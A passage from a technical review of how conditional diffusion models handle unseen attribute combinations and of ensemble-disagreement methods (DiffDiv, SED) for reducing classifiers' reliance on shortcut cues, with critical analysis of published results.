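In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied conditional diffusion models, which receive a description along with the noisy image. Their drawings varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained on four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. Three small classifiers then checked whether each generated image had the requested shape, colour and size.

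The model learned the training combinations first. Shape and size were roughly right by epoch 4, but nearly everything came out red, the most common colour in training. Around epoch 20, the model could produce blue in unseen combinations that differed from a training combination in only one property. The small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties, came out correctly only around epoch 40, and the improvement was sudden.

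Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. If the network acquires each of $n$ separate abilities with probability $p$ at every step, independently of the others, the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of having learned a single ability after 10 steps is 65%, but the chance of having learned all three is only 28%. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 88%. One slowly learned ability, in this case colour, can delay the whole combination.

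Longer training therefore had the opposite effect to the one on ColorDSprites, where it removed new combinations. This is probably because the model here was conditioned on requests. An unconditional model is trained to match how often each combination occurs, so its loss penalises any tendency to generate red hearts. A conditional model is never trained on the request "red heart", so no term of the loss penalises a correct answer to it. Its output for that request depends entirely on how it generalises from the other requests.

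That generalisation failed when Okawa and colleagues changed the training set so that the only small objects were blue triangles. When they asked for small red circles and small blue circles, the model produced small triangles for both. It had linked "small" with triangles, much as a model trained on the hearts and squares might link "heart" with green. Further training that included a large blue triangle did not help. When they added the missing small circles, the model forgot combinations it had learned before.

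The number of examples needed to prevent this varies by property. In another experiment, about 10 drawings of a large blue circle were enough for the model to start controlling colour. Shape required more, and the model made little progress on it until that threshold was reached. A training set with fully correlated features contains no such examples.

In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) report failures on a larger set of combinations. They trained conditional models on handwritten digits in ten colours, then requested specific pairs of digit and colour. Two classifiers identified the digit and colour in each image, and the conformity score is the percentage of images in which both match the request. The second column of scores comes from a different sampling method, explained below.

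| Training data | Request for the pair | Separate requests combined |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All pairs, some rarer than others | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some pairs missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

The model correctly produced pairs missing from its training data about a third of the time, compared with 1% for random answers. That is still a poor result for anyone who wants a particular image. Gaudi and colleagues regard the correct images as accidents of training, which is consistent with treating a red heart as a useful error.

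The other sampling method combines a request for the digit alone with a request for the colour alone. It uses the score, the direction in which to change a noisy image so that it becomes more probable, which follows from the network's estimate as $(\alpha_t \hat{x} - z_t)/\sigma_t^2$. Writing $s(\cdot)$ for the score under a request and $s(\varnothing)$ for the score without one, the rule is

$$s(\text{digit and colour}) = s(\text{digit}) + s(\text{colour}) - s(\varnothing).$$

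Combining separate requests for a digit and a colour is correct only if the two are independent given the image. A model trained on correlated data violates that condition. In the hearts and squares dataset, every image labelled "heart" is a green heart and every image labelled "red" is a red square. Combining "heart" with "red" therefore pulls the noisy image towards both a green heart and a red square, rather than towards a red heart.

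Gaudi and colleagues measured the violation of independence as the divergence between the model's joint predictions for digit and colour and the product of its separate predictions. The divergence rose from 0.16 when all digit-colour pairs were equally common in the training data to 0.30 when some were more common than others and 2.75 when some were missing. The models had reproduced the dependence between digit and colour in their training data.

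The same happened with photographs. *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) trained a model on every combination of gender and blond hair except blond women. Its conformity score was 41.3%, compared with 96.6% for a model trained on all four combinations. Some of the images meant to show blond women showed people with beards, because every blond person in the training set was a man.

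### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in what the models saw and in what counts as success.

| Experiment | Combinations in training | Sampling | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues, drawings | 3 of 81, none sharing a value | No request | Appear early, fade with training |
| Okawa and colleagues, first training set | 4 of 8, three of them one step from the fourth | On request | Appear later, nearest first |
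| Okawa and colleagues, altered set | 4 of 8, "small" only with blue triangles | On request | Small circles come out as triangles |
| Gaudi and colleagues, digits | Some of 100 pairs | On request | 33% correct |
| Gaudi and colleagues, blond hair | 3 of 4 | On request | 41% correct |

Scimeca and colleagues used the hardest training data. Gaudi and colleagues assume that each combination in training has a neighbour that differs from it in exactly one attribute, as do Okawa and colleagues in their successful experiments. For example, a large red circle and a large red triangle differ only in shape, so a model can learn shape separately from colour and size. The drawings used by Scimeca and colleagues allow no such comparison, because a green heart and a red square differ in both colour and shape.

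The measure of success was more lenient on ColorDSprites, however, where a malformed image counts as a success about 96% of the time. A random answer matches a request only once in eight on the circles and triangles and once in a hundred on the coloured digits. This difference alone may explain part of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

DiffDiv also uses its images for a different purpose. Its disagreement set needs a fair number of red hearts somewhere among the images, but the model does not have to produce one on demand. A model that got the combination right a third of the time could supply plenty, provided that its failures did not give the classifiers an easier way to disagree. The failures that Gaudi and colleagues found therefore count against an inherent ability to separate cues, but they do not rule out DiffDiv's more modest use of the images. Gaudi and colleagues also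 scored finished models, so their results do not show whether unseen pairs were more or less common earlier in training.

### Correcting the correlation with labels

Researchers who have labels for the attributes can work against the correlation directly. CoInD is the name of a training method as well as a paper. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(X \mid C_j, C_k) - s(X \mid C_j) - s(X \mid C_k) + s(X) \rVert^2,$$

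where $X$ is a noisy image and $C_j$ and $C_k$ are two of its attributes. The penalty is zero when a request for both attributes gives the same score as the two separate requests combined, so it trains the model to satisfy the condition that the sampling rule assumes.

On coloured digits with missing pairs, this raised the conformity score for combined requests from 7.4% to 52.4%. For blond women, the score rose from 41.3% to 85.4%. Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 faces covering all four combinations and trained a classifier to recognise blond hair. Its worst-group accuracy on real photographs was 80.7%, compared with 4.0% for ordinary training on the incomplete real data. Training on faces from the ordinary diffusion model, including those with beards, raised worst-group accuracy to 55.8%, so even flawed images of a missing combination can help considerably. However, overall accuracy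 was lower with CoInD (84.1%) than with the ordinary model (90.0%).

CoInD helped much less with smiling men, another combination that the authors removed from the training photographs. The ordinary model produced smiling men 2.5% of the time when asked, and CoInD 8.6%. When the authors combined separate requests, CoInD scored 8.8%, while an older approach that trains one model per attribute scored 24.2%. However, CoInD's images looked more like real photographs by a standard measure of image quality.

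Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, correct an existing model instead of training a new one. Their method, DR-Diff, gives each training example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute})},$$

which is large for rare combinations. Suppose that hearts and squares are equally common, 90% of the hearts are green and 90% of the squares are red. A red heart then has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and a green heart has a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. The existing model predicts the noise in an example as $\hat{\varepsilon}$, and further training moves the network towards the target

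$$\hat{\varepsilon} + \eta\, w\,(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The correction towards the true noise $\varepsilon$ is therefore strongest for the rare combinations. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that the ideal form of this update does not increase the error on data with independent attributes, provided that $\eta w$ stays below 2. They set $\eta$ to 1 and cap the weights at 1.9 to meet this condition. The red heart's weight of 5 would drop to 1.9, so the method would only partly correct a correlation as strong as this one.

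Tests on artificial data compared generated points with true ones for very rare combinations. On points that lie along a rolled-up sheet, DR-Diff reduced the median distance from the existing model's 4.79 to 3.66, about the same as the 3.77 of a weighted model trained from scratch. DR-Diff needed 40 further epochs, while training from scratch took 100 to 200. On a simpler dataset of clusters, the existing model was already good and the gain was negligible. Amplifying the effect of the request, a common way to make a conditional model follow it more closely, doubled the distance on the cluster dataset because it pulled the points towards combinations that were frequent in training.

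Adding generated examples modestly improved results on real data. In predictions of who would pass the bar exam, it reduced the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white candidates from 51 to 44 percentage points. Duplicating misclassified examples instead reduced the gap to 31 points, with slightly lower overall accuracy. These figures come from a single run, and the data were tables and numerical summaries of text, not images.

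Neither DR-Diff nor CoInD can start from fully correlated features. DR-Diff requires every combination to have nonzero probability, since otherwise the weight involves a division by zero and there is no example to apply it to. CoInD can handle missing combinations but relies on the single-attribute neighbours. In the hearts and squares, the labels "heart" and "green" apply to exactly the same drawings, so the data doesn't show which property each label refers to. Both methods also need attribute labels for the training set, including the group labels that DiffDiv is meant to do without.

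### New images that keep the old correlation

Two studies from 2025 seem at first to support early stopping as a way to get new combinations. Both address a puzzle similar to the red heart one. A diffusion model that minimised its loss perfectly on a finite training set would only reproduce the training images, yet large models usually generate new ones.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Between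 these two points, the models generated good images that were not copies, and this period lengthened as the dataset grew.

Diffusion models take longer to start copying their training images when the dataset is larger, even when they see each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues computed every step from all the images at once, so that each model had seen every image the same number of times after a given number of steps. The delay was still proportional to the size of the dataset.

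They explain this by dividing the score of the training set into a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample from the same source, and an irregular part, which depends on the particular images. Networks learn smooth functions faster. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) give a similar account, in which memorising requires a separate local correction around each training image. With $P$ images, each correction affects only about $1/P$ of the average loss, so the time needed to learn it is proportional to $P$. They found the same proportionality in models of about half a billion parameters trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and in models that generate text.

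Favero and colleagues also trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and generated images from both, using the same starting noise. Before the models began to memorise their training images, they generated nearly identical faces. Afterwards, each model's images drifted towards its own training set. A model therefore approaches the distribution that both sets came from before it starts to memorise.

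In the hearts and squares example, the distribution the model learns already ties colour to shape. If two people each collected their own green hearts and red squares, models trained on the two sets would presumably also converge on the same drawings of green hearts and red squares in new sizes and positions. None of these would be copies, but none would be cue-conflict examples either. A model can therefore pass a test for copying, which compares its images with the training images, and still fail a test for a broken correlation, which has to compare them with images in which colour and shape vary separately.

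The timing probably differs as well. The link between colour and shape is a property of the whole data source rather than of particular drawings, so a model should learn it along with the smooth part of the score, in a time that does not depend on the number of images. If so, adding more green hearts and red squares would delay copying without prolonging the originative phase. Scimeca and colleagues used only one training set of each kind, so this prediction remains untested. Their results do suggest that the new drawings faded long before memorisation. In the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, copying began after about 300 training steps per image in the training set, which at 512 images per step is about 150,000 epochs. The originative phase on ColorDSprites ended around epoch 100. The comparison is rough because Scimeca and colleagues trained with Adam, which considerably shortened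 both time scales when Bonnaire and colleagues used it.

"Early stopping" thus means different things in the two lines of work. Favero and colleagues recommend stopping when memorisation begins, which a user can detect when the loss on held-out images starts to rise. To get red hearts, the user has to stop earlier, while the model still fits its source imperfectly. The user cannot find that point from the loss on held-out images, because those images come from the same source and also contain no red hearts, so the loss keeps falling as the new combinations disappear. The judge used to locate the phase on ColorDSprites had learned from all 81 combinations, which a user who needs DiffDiv does not have. Scimeca and colleagues suggest stopping at the epoch whose images make the ensemble's predictions most varied for the smallest loss of accuracy on the training task.

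## Disagreement on images from a diffusion model (DiffDiv)

DiffDiv trains an ensemble to disagree on images from a partly trained diffusion model, which avoids the need to collect new images. The method has several versions, whose results differ. Scimeca and colleagues presented the first at a workshop in 2023. In *Shortcut Bias Mitigation via Ensemble Diversity Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) changed how they set the strength of the disagreement and, in revisions up to April 2025, added a second collection of faces. They gave a talk on it at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

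### The procedure

DiffDiv works as follows.

1. Train a diffusion model on the fully correlated images and save copies of it at different points in training.
2. Pick a copy from the phase in which the images already resemble the data but some still show new combinations of cues.
3. Generate 3,000 images and use all of them, without removing malformed ones.
4. Train 100 ResNet-18 networks together. Each has the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled images, and a second loss rewards the ensemble for disagreeing on the generated ones.

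The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{disagree}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the disagreement.

The experiments use the ColorDSprites drawings, which have three classes and four cues, and two collections of face photographs. UTKFace has two classes and three cues (ethnicity, gender and age), and CelebA has two classes and two cues (pale skin and an oval face). For comparison, Scimeca and colleagues also trained ensembles with no disagreement loss, and others with real cue-conflict images in place of the generated ones. The real images show how well the disagreement loss works with a proper disagreement set, so any further shortfall with generated images comes from the diffusion model.

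### Five ways to reward disagreement

Scimeca and colleagues tried five disagreement losses. For one unlabelled image, let $f_i$ be the list of probabilities that network $i$ gives to the classes, let $\hat{y}_i$ be its most probable class, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average of the lists over all $N$ networks. Two of the losses, called l1 and l2, reward networks for being far from this average:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar{f} \rVert_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar{f} \rVert_2^2.$$

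The first sums the absolute differences over the classes, and the second sums their squares. The paper describes $\bar{f}$ as a moving average, but its formulas use the plain average over the ensemble.

The loss called cross treats each network's answer as a label that the others should get wrong:

$$-\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_i, \hat{y}_j) + \mathrm{CE}(f_j, \hat{y}_i)}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(f_i, \hat{y}_j)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that network $i$ gives to network $j$'s answer. The one called kl uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two lists of probabilities in full:

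$$-\sum_{i \neq j} \sum_a f_i(a) \log \frac{f_i(a)}{f_j(a)}.$$

Suppose two networks classify a red heart. The table shows how much each loss rewards the pair, given the probabilities they assign to "heart". The kl values are averaged over the two directions.

| Loss | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| l2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
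| cross | 0.11 | 0.31 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| kl | 0 | 0.27 | 1.76 | 6.89 |

The l1 and l2 rewards level off once the networks disagree confidently. The other two rewards keep growing as the networks become more certain, so a pair that already disagrees can still lower its loss by making its predictions more extreme. D-BAT's loss lacks this property because it approaches zero when two classifiers confidently contradict each other.

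The fifth loss, div, comes from DivDis. It adds the mutual information between every pair of networks to a term that keeps each network's answers balanced. The 2023 workshop paper prints the formula as DivDis does, but the April 2025 version leaves out one of the two marginal distributions, the overall frequencies with which each network gives each answer. This is probably a misprint. If the program made the same omission, the term for a pair would be

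$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)} = I(f_i, f_j) - H(f_j),$$

where $H(f_j)$ is the entropy of network $j$'s answers over the whole set. Training would still push the networks towards independence, but it would put much more weight on balanced answers. With 100 networks and equally common classes, the weight on balance would be 100 times as large.

Using 100 networks also changes what these losses reward, because with two classes the networks cannot all disagree with one another. If $k$ networks answer "heart" for an image, $k(100-k)$ of the 4,950 pairs disagree, which is at most 2,500. An ensemble of 50 colour classifiers and 50 shape classifiers reaches this maximum on every red heart and green square. But an ensemble of 100 networks that memorise arbitrary answers for the unlabelled images also reaches it if the answers split evenly on each image. The l1, l2, cross and kl losses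 reward both ensembles equally if the networks are equally confident.

The div loss favours the arbitrary answers. Two colour classifiers have the highest possible mutual information, and in the ensemble split 50 and 50 between two cues, nearly half of the pairs use the same cue. Since the drawings have only four labelled cues, 100 networks can be independent only if most of them follow patterns unrelated to those cues. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis stopped reducing its disagreement loss properly with more than about eight heads. DiffDiv trains separate networks, so the same limit may not apply, but an ensemble of 100 is far larger than those for which DivDis is known to work.

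### How many networks stopped using the shortcut

Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the cue it predicted most accurately on cue-conflict images. The table shows how many of the 100 networks they assigned to the shortcut in the latest version of the experiments. The ranges cover the five disagreement losses.

| Dataset | Shortcut cue | No disagreement | Generated images | Real cue-conflict images |
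|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | Colour | 100 | 89–96 | 84–99 |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 100 | 77–98 | 62–94 |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 100 | 91–100 | 86–100 |

Scimeca and colleagues write in their abstract that disagreement on generated images is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". The table doesn't support this for the ensemble as a whole. In the best case for the drawings, 89 networks still follow colour, so a majority vote would follow it too. On CelebA, every network still relied on pale skin with at least one of the losses.

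A weaker version of the claim holds better. If a user needs only one network that has stopped using the shortcut, 4 to 11 candidates on the drawings and 2 to 23 on UTKFace may be enough. DivDis works on the same principle. But a network that no longer follows colour may not follow the intended cue either. The 2023 workshop paper's results for generated images show how many networks followed each cue.

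| Loss | Colour | Scale | Orientation | Shape | Ethnicity | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| cross | 89 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| div | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| kl | 75 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| l1 | 79 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 62 | 33 | 5 |
| l2 | 78 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Most of the networks that no longer relied on colour relied on scale instead, the next cue in the order that the card-sorting experiments found. If the task is to recognise shapes, the div ensemble contains no suitable networks, and the best of the other ensembles contains five. Disagreement therefore reduces reliance on the easiest cue, but mostly shifts it to the next easiest.

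The two versions also differ in how many networks still relied on ethnicity after training with generated images: as few as 54 in the 2023 experiments, compared with 77 in the later ones. The later version chose $\gamma$ with a systematic search that took accuracy into account, so part of the larger shift in 2023 may have come from a stronger disagreement loss. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments, so the two versions are the only evidence of how stable these numbers are.

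The text and tables do not match in places. Scimeca and colleagues write in the workshop paper that about 10% to 30% of the networks moved away from colour with either kind of image, but their table gives 6% to 25% for generated images and 9% to 33% for real ones. They also call the results from the two kinds of image largely comparable. That is fair for the drawings, but on UTKFace, the cross loss moved 19 networks away from ethnicity with real images and only one with generated images.

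DiffDiv bases the comparison mainly on prediction diversity, which measures how much the networks' outputs vary. Diversity with generated images was within 5% of that with real images, and both were typically over 50% higher than in an ordinary ensemble. The cross result for UTKFace shows that the networks' outputs can vary even when almost all the networks still use the same cue.

### Networks that got worse at the task

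Assigning each network to its highest-scoring cue hides partial reliance. A network with 41% accuracy for scale and 40% for colour counts as a scale network, and one whose accuracy for colour falls from 100% to 60% still counts as a colour network.

Networks that have learned very little cause a bigger problem. If a network guesses at random, chance determines which of the four cues gets the highest score, and three times out of four it will be a cue other than colour. Under the rule, the network would then count as having stopped using the shortcut.

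Scimeca and colleagues found that the disagreement losses considerably lowered accuracy on held-out images in which all the cues still matched, as in training. A network that switched completely from colour to scale could still classify every such image correctly, so any drop in accuracy means that some networks no longer follow any single cue well.

A rough calculation shows how much of the shift guessing could explain. If the whole drop in accuracy came from networks that guess at random, and the rest performed as well as ordinary networks, the share of guessing networks would be $(A_0 - A)/(A_0 - 1/L)$, where $A_0$ is the accuracy without disagreement, $A$ is the accuracy with it, and $L$ is the number of classes. With $K$ cues, a fraction $(K-1)/K$ of the guessing networks would land on a cue other than the shortcut. The next table compares this prediction with the 2023 results for generated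 images.

| Dataset and loss | Accuracy | Left the shortcut | Expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, none | 100.0% | 0 | 0 |
| ColorDSprites, cross | 80.3% | 11 | 22 |
| ColorDSprites, div | 90.4% | 6 | 11 |
| ColorDSprites, kl | 61.8% | 25 | 43 |
| ColorDSprites, l1 | 67.6% | 21 | 36 |
| ColorDSprites, l2 | 69.5% | 22 | 34 |
| UTKFace, none | 93.1% | 0 | 0 |
| UTKFace, cross | 89.7% | 1 | 5 |
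| UTKFace, div | 88.6% | 2 | 7 |
| UTKFace, kl | 58.8% | 46 | 53 |
| UTKFace, l1 | 65.5% | 38 | 43 |
| UTKFace, l2 | 65.9% | 41 | 42 |

In every row, guessing alone could have produced a shift at least as large as the one observed. This doesn't prove that the networks were guessing, and some results suggest otherwise. Guessing networks should spread evenly over the remaining cues, but with l1 on UTKFace, 33 networks were counted under gender and only 5 under age. Many of the 33 probably did respond to gender, at least weakly. With kl, the split was 21 to 25, which is about what guessing would give.

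The kl ensemble also contained networks that did worse than guessing on UTKFace images that resemble the training set. Its average accuracy on these images was 58.8%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. If every network had scored at least 50%, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 19 points.

A network might do this by following ethnicity with the classes swapped. It would depend entirely on ethnicity but score zero when the test labels follow ethnicity. If the new combinations of the three cues are equally common, it would score 67% for both gender and age, so the rule would assign it to one of those. Reporting each network's accuracy for every cue, along with its accuracy on ordinary images, would show which networks are guessing and which follow a cue with the classes swapped.

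Scimeca and colleagues show such a profile for ten networks from each ensemble. Several rely less on the main shortcut than ordinary networks do, and a few rely more on another cue, such as scale in the drawings. So some networks do switch cues, but ten selected networks are not enough to tell how common this is.

The latest version also reports accuracy gains of 0.45 to 8.16 percentage points on cues other than the shortcut. These gains are small compared with what a complete switch to another cue would produce. A network that uses only colour classifies at most about a third of the drawings correctly when the labels follow another cue, so even eight more points would leave it far from recognising that cue reliably.

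### A larger set of real images

Scimeca and colleagues tested whether the ensembles had too few unlabelled examples by enlarging the disagreement set to include as many real cue-conflict images as there were labelled images. The table shows how many networks still relied on the shortcut, and the ensemble's average accuracy on images like those in training.

| Loss | Colour | Accuracy | Ethnicity | Accuracy | Pale skin | Accuracy |
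|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100.0% | 100 | 92.0% | 100 | 85.7% |
| cross | 92 | 84.9% | 73 | 85.8% | 99 | 75.1% |
| div | 82 | 82.0% | 76 | 84.4% | 100 | 84.3% |
| kl | 90 | 80.1% | 68 | 82.0% | 100 | 81.2% |
| l1 | 90 | 79.9% | 66 | 83.2% | 86 | 72.4% |
| l2 | 86 | 74.5% | 58 | 76.1% | 88 | 65.1% |

It is hard to tell how much larger these sets were. Three thousand images would be more than the UTKFace training set of 1,634. However, the paper says its search for $\gamma$ followed the main experiments with real images, and that search used a disagreement set 30% as large as the training set. If the main experiments did the same, the number of real images roughly tripled.

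UTKFace gives the best evidence in the paper that disagreement can make networks switch cues. With the div loss, the number of networks that switched away from ethnicity rose from 6 to 24. With l1, 34 networks switched, all of them to gender, while accuracy fell by less than nine points. Guessing would account for only about 14 of the 34. For every loss, the shift was larger than guessing could explain, given the drop in accuracy. Even so, most networks in every ensemble still used ethnicity.

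The other datasets improved little. On the drawings, 1 to 7 more networks stopped relying on colour than before. On CelebA, the range stayed at 86 to 100. The two losses that moved networks away from pale skin also had the lowest accuracies, and no more networks moved than guessing would produce.

The benefit on UTKFace also differed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 workshop paper, enlarging the set helped the cross loss most, with 39 networks moving away from the ethnicity cue, while div hardly changed (from 8 to 9). In the later version, Scimeca and colleagues found that div improved most. These differences make it hard to recommend one loss over another.

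The experiment used only real images, so it does not show whether 30,000 generated images would work better than 3,000. A user could easily test this, because a diffusion model can produce as many images as needed. Scimeca and colleagues generated about 100,000 from copies of the model at different stages of training.

### Information from outside the training set

DiffDiv trains its ensembles without group labels or new photographs, but Scimeca and colleagues used other information to set up the method and evaluate the results. A new user would need a substitute for that information.

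They chose $\gamma$ using real cue-conflict images. For each loss, they trained ensembles of 100 networks with values of $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 10, using a disagreement set of real images. They then measured accuracy, and measured prediction diversity on a separate set of real images with uncorrelated cues. As $\gamma$ grows, diversity rises and accuracy falls, and they picked the value where the two curves cross. This crossing point depends on the scaling of the two axes, so it has no particular meaning for the choice of cue.

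The search needed a collection of images in which the cues conflict, though it didn't need shortcut labels for each image. For the drawings, 30% of the training set is about 10,500 real images, over three times the number of generated images that DiffDiv uses. A user with such a collection could train the ensemble to disagree on it directly, without a diffusion model.

A value of $\gamma$ that worked everywhere would solve this problem. Each of the five losses had the same value for UTKFace and CelebA, which is a little encouraging. But for the drawings, the best weight was 0.5 instead of 5 for div, and 0.5 instead of 2 for cross. A user with a new type of image would not know which value to choose.

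Choosing how long to train the diffusion model also relied on outside information, because the classifier that identified the right phase for the drawings had been trained on every combination of cues. Scimeca and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no such classifier, which is to stop where prediction diversity rises most for the smallest drop in accuracy. To find this point, the user trains an ensemble on images from each saved copy of the diffusion model and compares the results, with both quantities rescaled to the same range. On the drawings, this gave much the same phase as the classifier for all five losses.

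Such a signal could make the method usable in practice, but it has three weaknesses. First, comparing ten copies of the diffusion model with ensembles of 100 requires training 1,000 networks. Second, the signal avoids outside data only if the user can measure diversity on images already at hand, and in the search for $\gamma$, diversity was measured on real uncorrelated images. Third, and most importantly, diversity can rise without any network changing its cue, as the UTKFace results for the cross loss showed. The agreement with the classifier on one set of simple drawings is too little evidence that the signal will identify the right phase for photographs.

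Finally, the researchers chose which ensemble members to keep by testing them on each cue separately, which requires labelled images in which the cues conflict. Anyone using DiffDiv in practice has to make the same choice. The formula that Lee and colleagues proved for random labels gives an idea of how many labels this takes. Picking the best of 100 networks with 95% certainty takes about 265 labels if it beats the second best by 25 percentage points, compared with 140 for two heads. These labels have to come from the setting where the classifier will be used, which again means collecting images there.

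The less laborious option in DivDis, labelling the images on which the heads differ most, may not work well with generated images, because the networks may disagree most on malformed images that no person could label. Removing these first would help, but a person or a program would have to identify them.

### How the generated images could mislead the ensemble

Generated images moved fewer networks away from ethnicity than real ones did, but the results do not show why. The mix of combinations in the generated images and visible traces of the generation process could each contribute. Scimeca and colleagues did not vary either property separately, so what follows is inference from the experiments on DivDis and D-BAT.

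The mix determines the spurious ratio. Among real cue-conflict drawings, 24 of the 78 combinations still pair each colour with its usual shape, so the ratio is 0.31 if all 78 are equally common and shape is the intended cue. With three balanced classes, colour and shape are independent at a ratio of one third, so the real drawings were almost ideal for the div loss. Yet only 9 networks stopped relying on colour when trained with these drawings in the 2023 experiments, so a better mix would not have been enough for this loss.

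Generated images have a higher ratio, because many of them repeat the combinations from training. If a share $g$ shows new combinations, spread evenly over the 78, the ratio is

$$r = (1 - g) + 0.31\,g.$$

With a hypothetical share of 30%, this is 0.79. As the diffusion model trains for longer, $g$ falls and the ratio approaches 1.

A high ratio should be particularly harmful for l1, l2, cross and kl. Like D-BAT's loss, they reward different answers even on green hearts, where the labels require agreement, so accuracy on ordinary images should fall. In the 2023 UTKFace results, accuracy was 0.7 to 5 points lower with generated images than with real ones for all five losses, which fits this prediction. For the drawings, however, accuracy was higher with generated images for all five.

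Artefacts could explain this reversal. A diffusion model may leave slightly blurred edges, faint noise in flat areas or colours that do not quite match the originals. Such traces would have the same effect as the grey paper that can mislead D-BAT. The networks could disagree on every generated image, including green hearts, and still use colour on real test drawings, which have no such traces.

An ensemble of this kind would have high diversity on generated images and fairly high accuracy on ordinary ones, but nearly all its members would rely on the shortcut. The div ensemble on the drawings comes close to this, with 90.4% accuracy and 94 networks relying on colour. With real images, which have no such artefacts, its accuracy was only 74.4%. But artefacts cannot fully explain why networks kept relying on colour, because 91 also did so with the real images.

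Malformed drawings make the same problem worse. A brown smear has no clear colour or shape, so networks can disagree about it without learning anything about either cue. Malformed drawings and new combinations are most common early in training, so stopping earlier lowers the spurious ratio but probably makes the images easier to recognise as generated.

ColorDSprites contains real drawings of every combination, so it would allow a direct test. If the members of an ensemble disagree on generated green hearts but agree on real ones, they are probably responding to traces of the generation process. A researcher could then add a little noise to the labelled drawings and let the diffusion model remove it, so that the labelled and generated images carry similar traces. If more networks then stopped relying on colour, the traces had been part of the problem. If the number stayed the same, the combinations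 in the images or the disagreement loss would be the more likely cause.

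## Choosing which examples to disagree on (SED and ACE)

DiffDiv generates images for its networks to disagree on, but many of those images repeat the training combinations, and artefacts may give the networks an easy way to disagree. Rubinstein, Scimeca, Teney and Oh, who had helped develop DiffDiv, later used the labelled training images instead. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), trains ensemble members to disagree mainly on the images that are hardest for the ensemble (*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*). ACE, proposed by Daniels and colleagues, still needs unlabelled images but trains classifiers to disagree on only some of them.

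### A weight for hard training images

SED gives every training image a weight that sets how strongly the networks should disagree on it. Let $c_n$ be the cross-entropy loss on image $n$ when the members' outputs are averaged, and let $\bar{c}$ be the mean of these losses over the current batch. The weight is

$$\alpha_n = \frac{c_n}{\bar{c}^{\,2}}.$$

The numerator makes the weight larger for images the ensemble gets wrong. Dividing by $\bar{c}$ twice makes the average weight in a batch $1/\bar{c}$, which is small early in training and grows as the ensemble improves. Dividing only once would keep the average at 1 for every batch, even at the start of training, when a high loss only means that the networks have learned nothing yet.

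The table works this out for an invented batch of three images at two points in training.

| Image | Early: probability of correct class | Early: weight | Later: probability of correct class | Later: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 4.61 |

Early on, the mean loss is 4.61 and all three weights are small. Later, the mean loss is 0.51, and image C has more than five times the weight of image B.

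For an ensemble of $M$ networks and $N$ training images, the full objective is

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \mathrm{CE}(f_m, x_n) + \frac{\lambda}{NM(M-1)} \sum_n \alpha_n \sum_{m<l} A(f_m, f_l, x_n),$$

where $A$ is D-BAT's agreement loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the disagreement. Training treats $\alpha_n$ as a constant, so the networks cannot lower the loss by changing the weights.

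Every image in this sum also has a label that all the networks are supposed to match, so the two terms conflict. Take two networks, two classes and $\lambda = 1$, and hold an image's weight fixed. The total loss on that image is then lowest when one network gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the other gives it

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha_n}.$$

In the later batch, the value is 0.71 for image A, 0.54 for image B and 0.18 for image C. When an image's weight exceeds 1, the second network lowers the loss by misclassifying that image. The average weight rises above 1 when the mean loss falls below 1, and it keeps rising as the ensemble fits its training set better.

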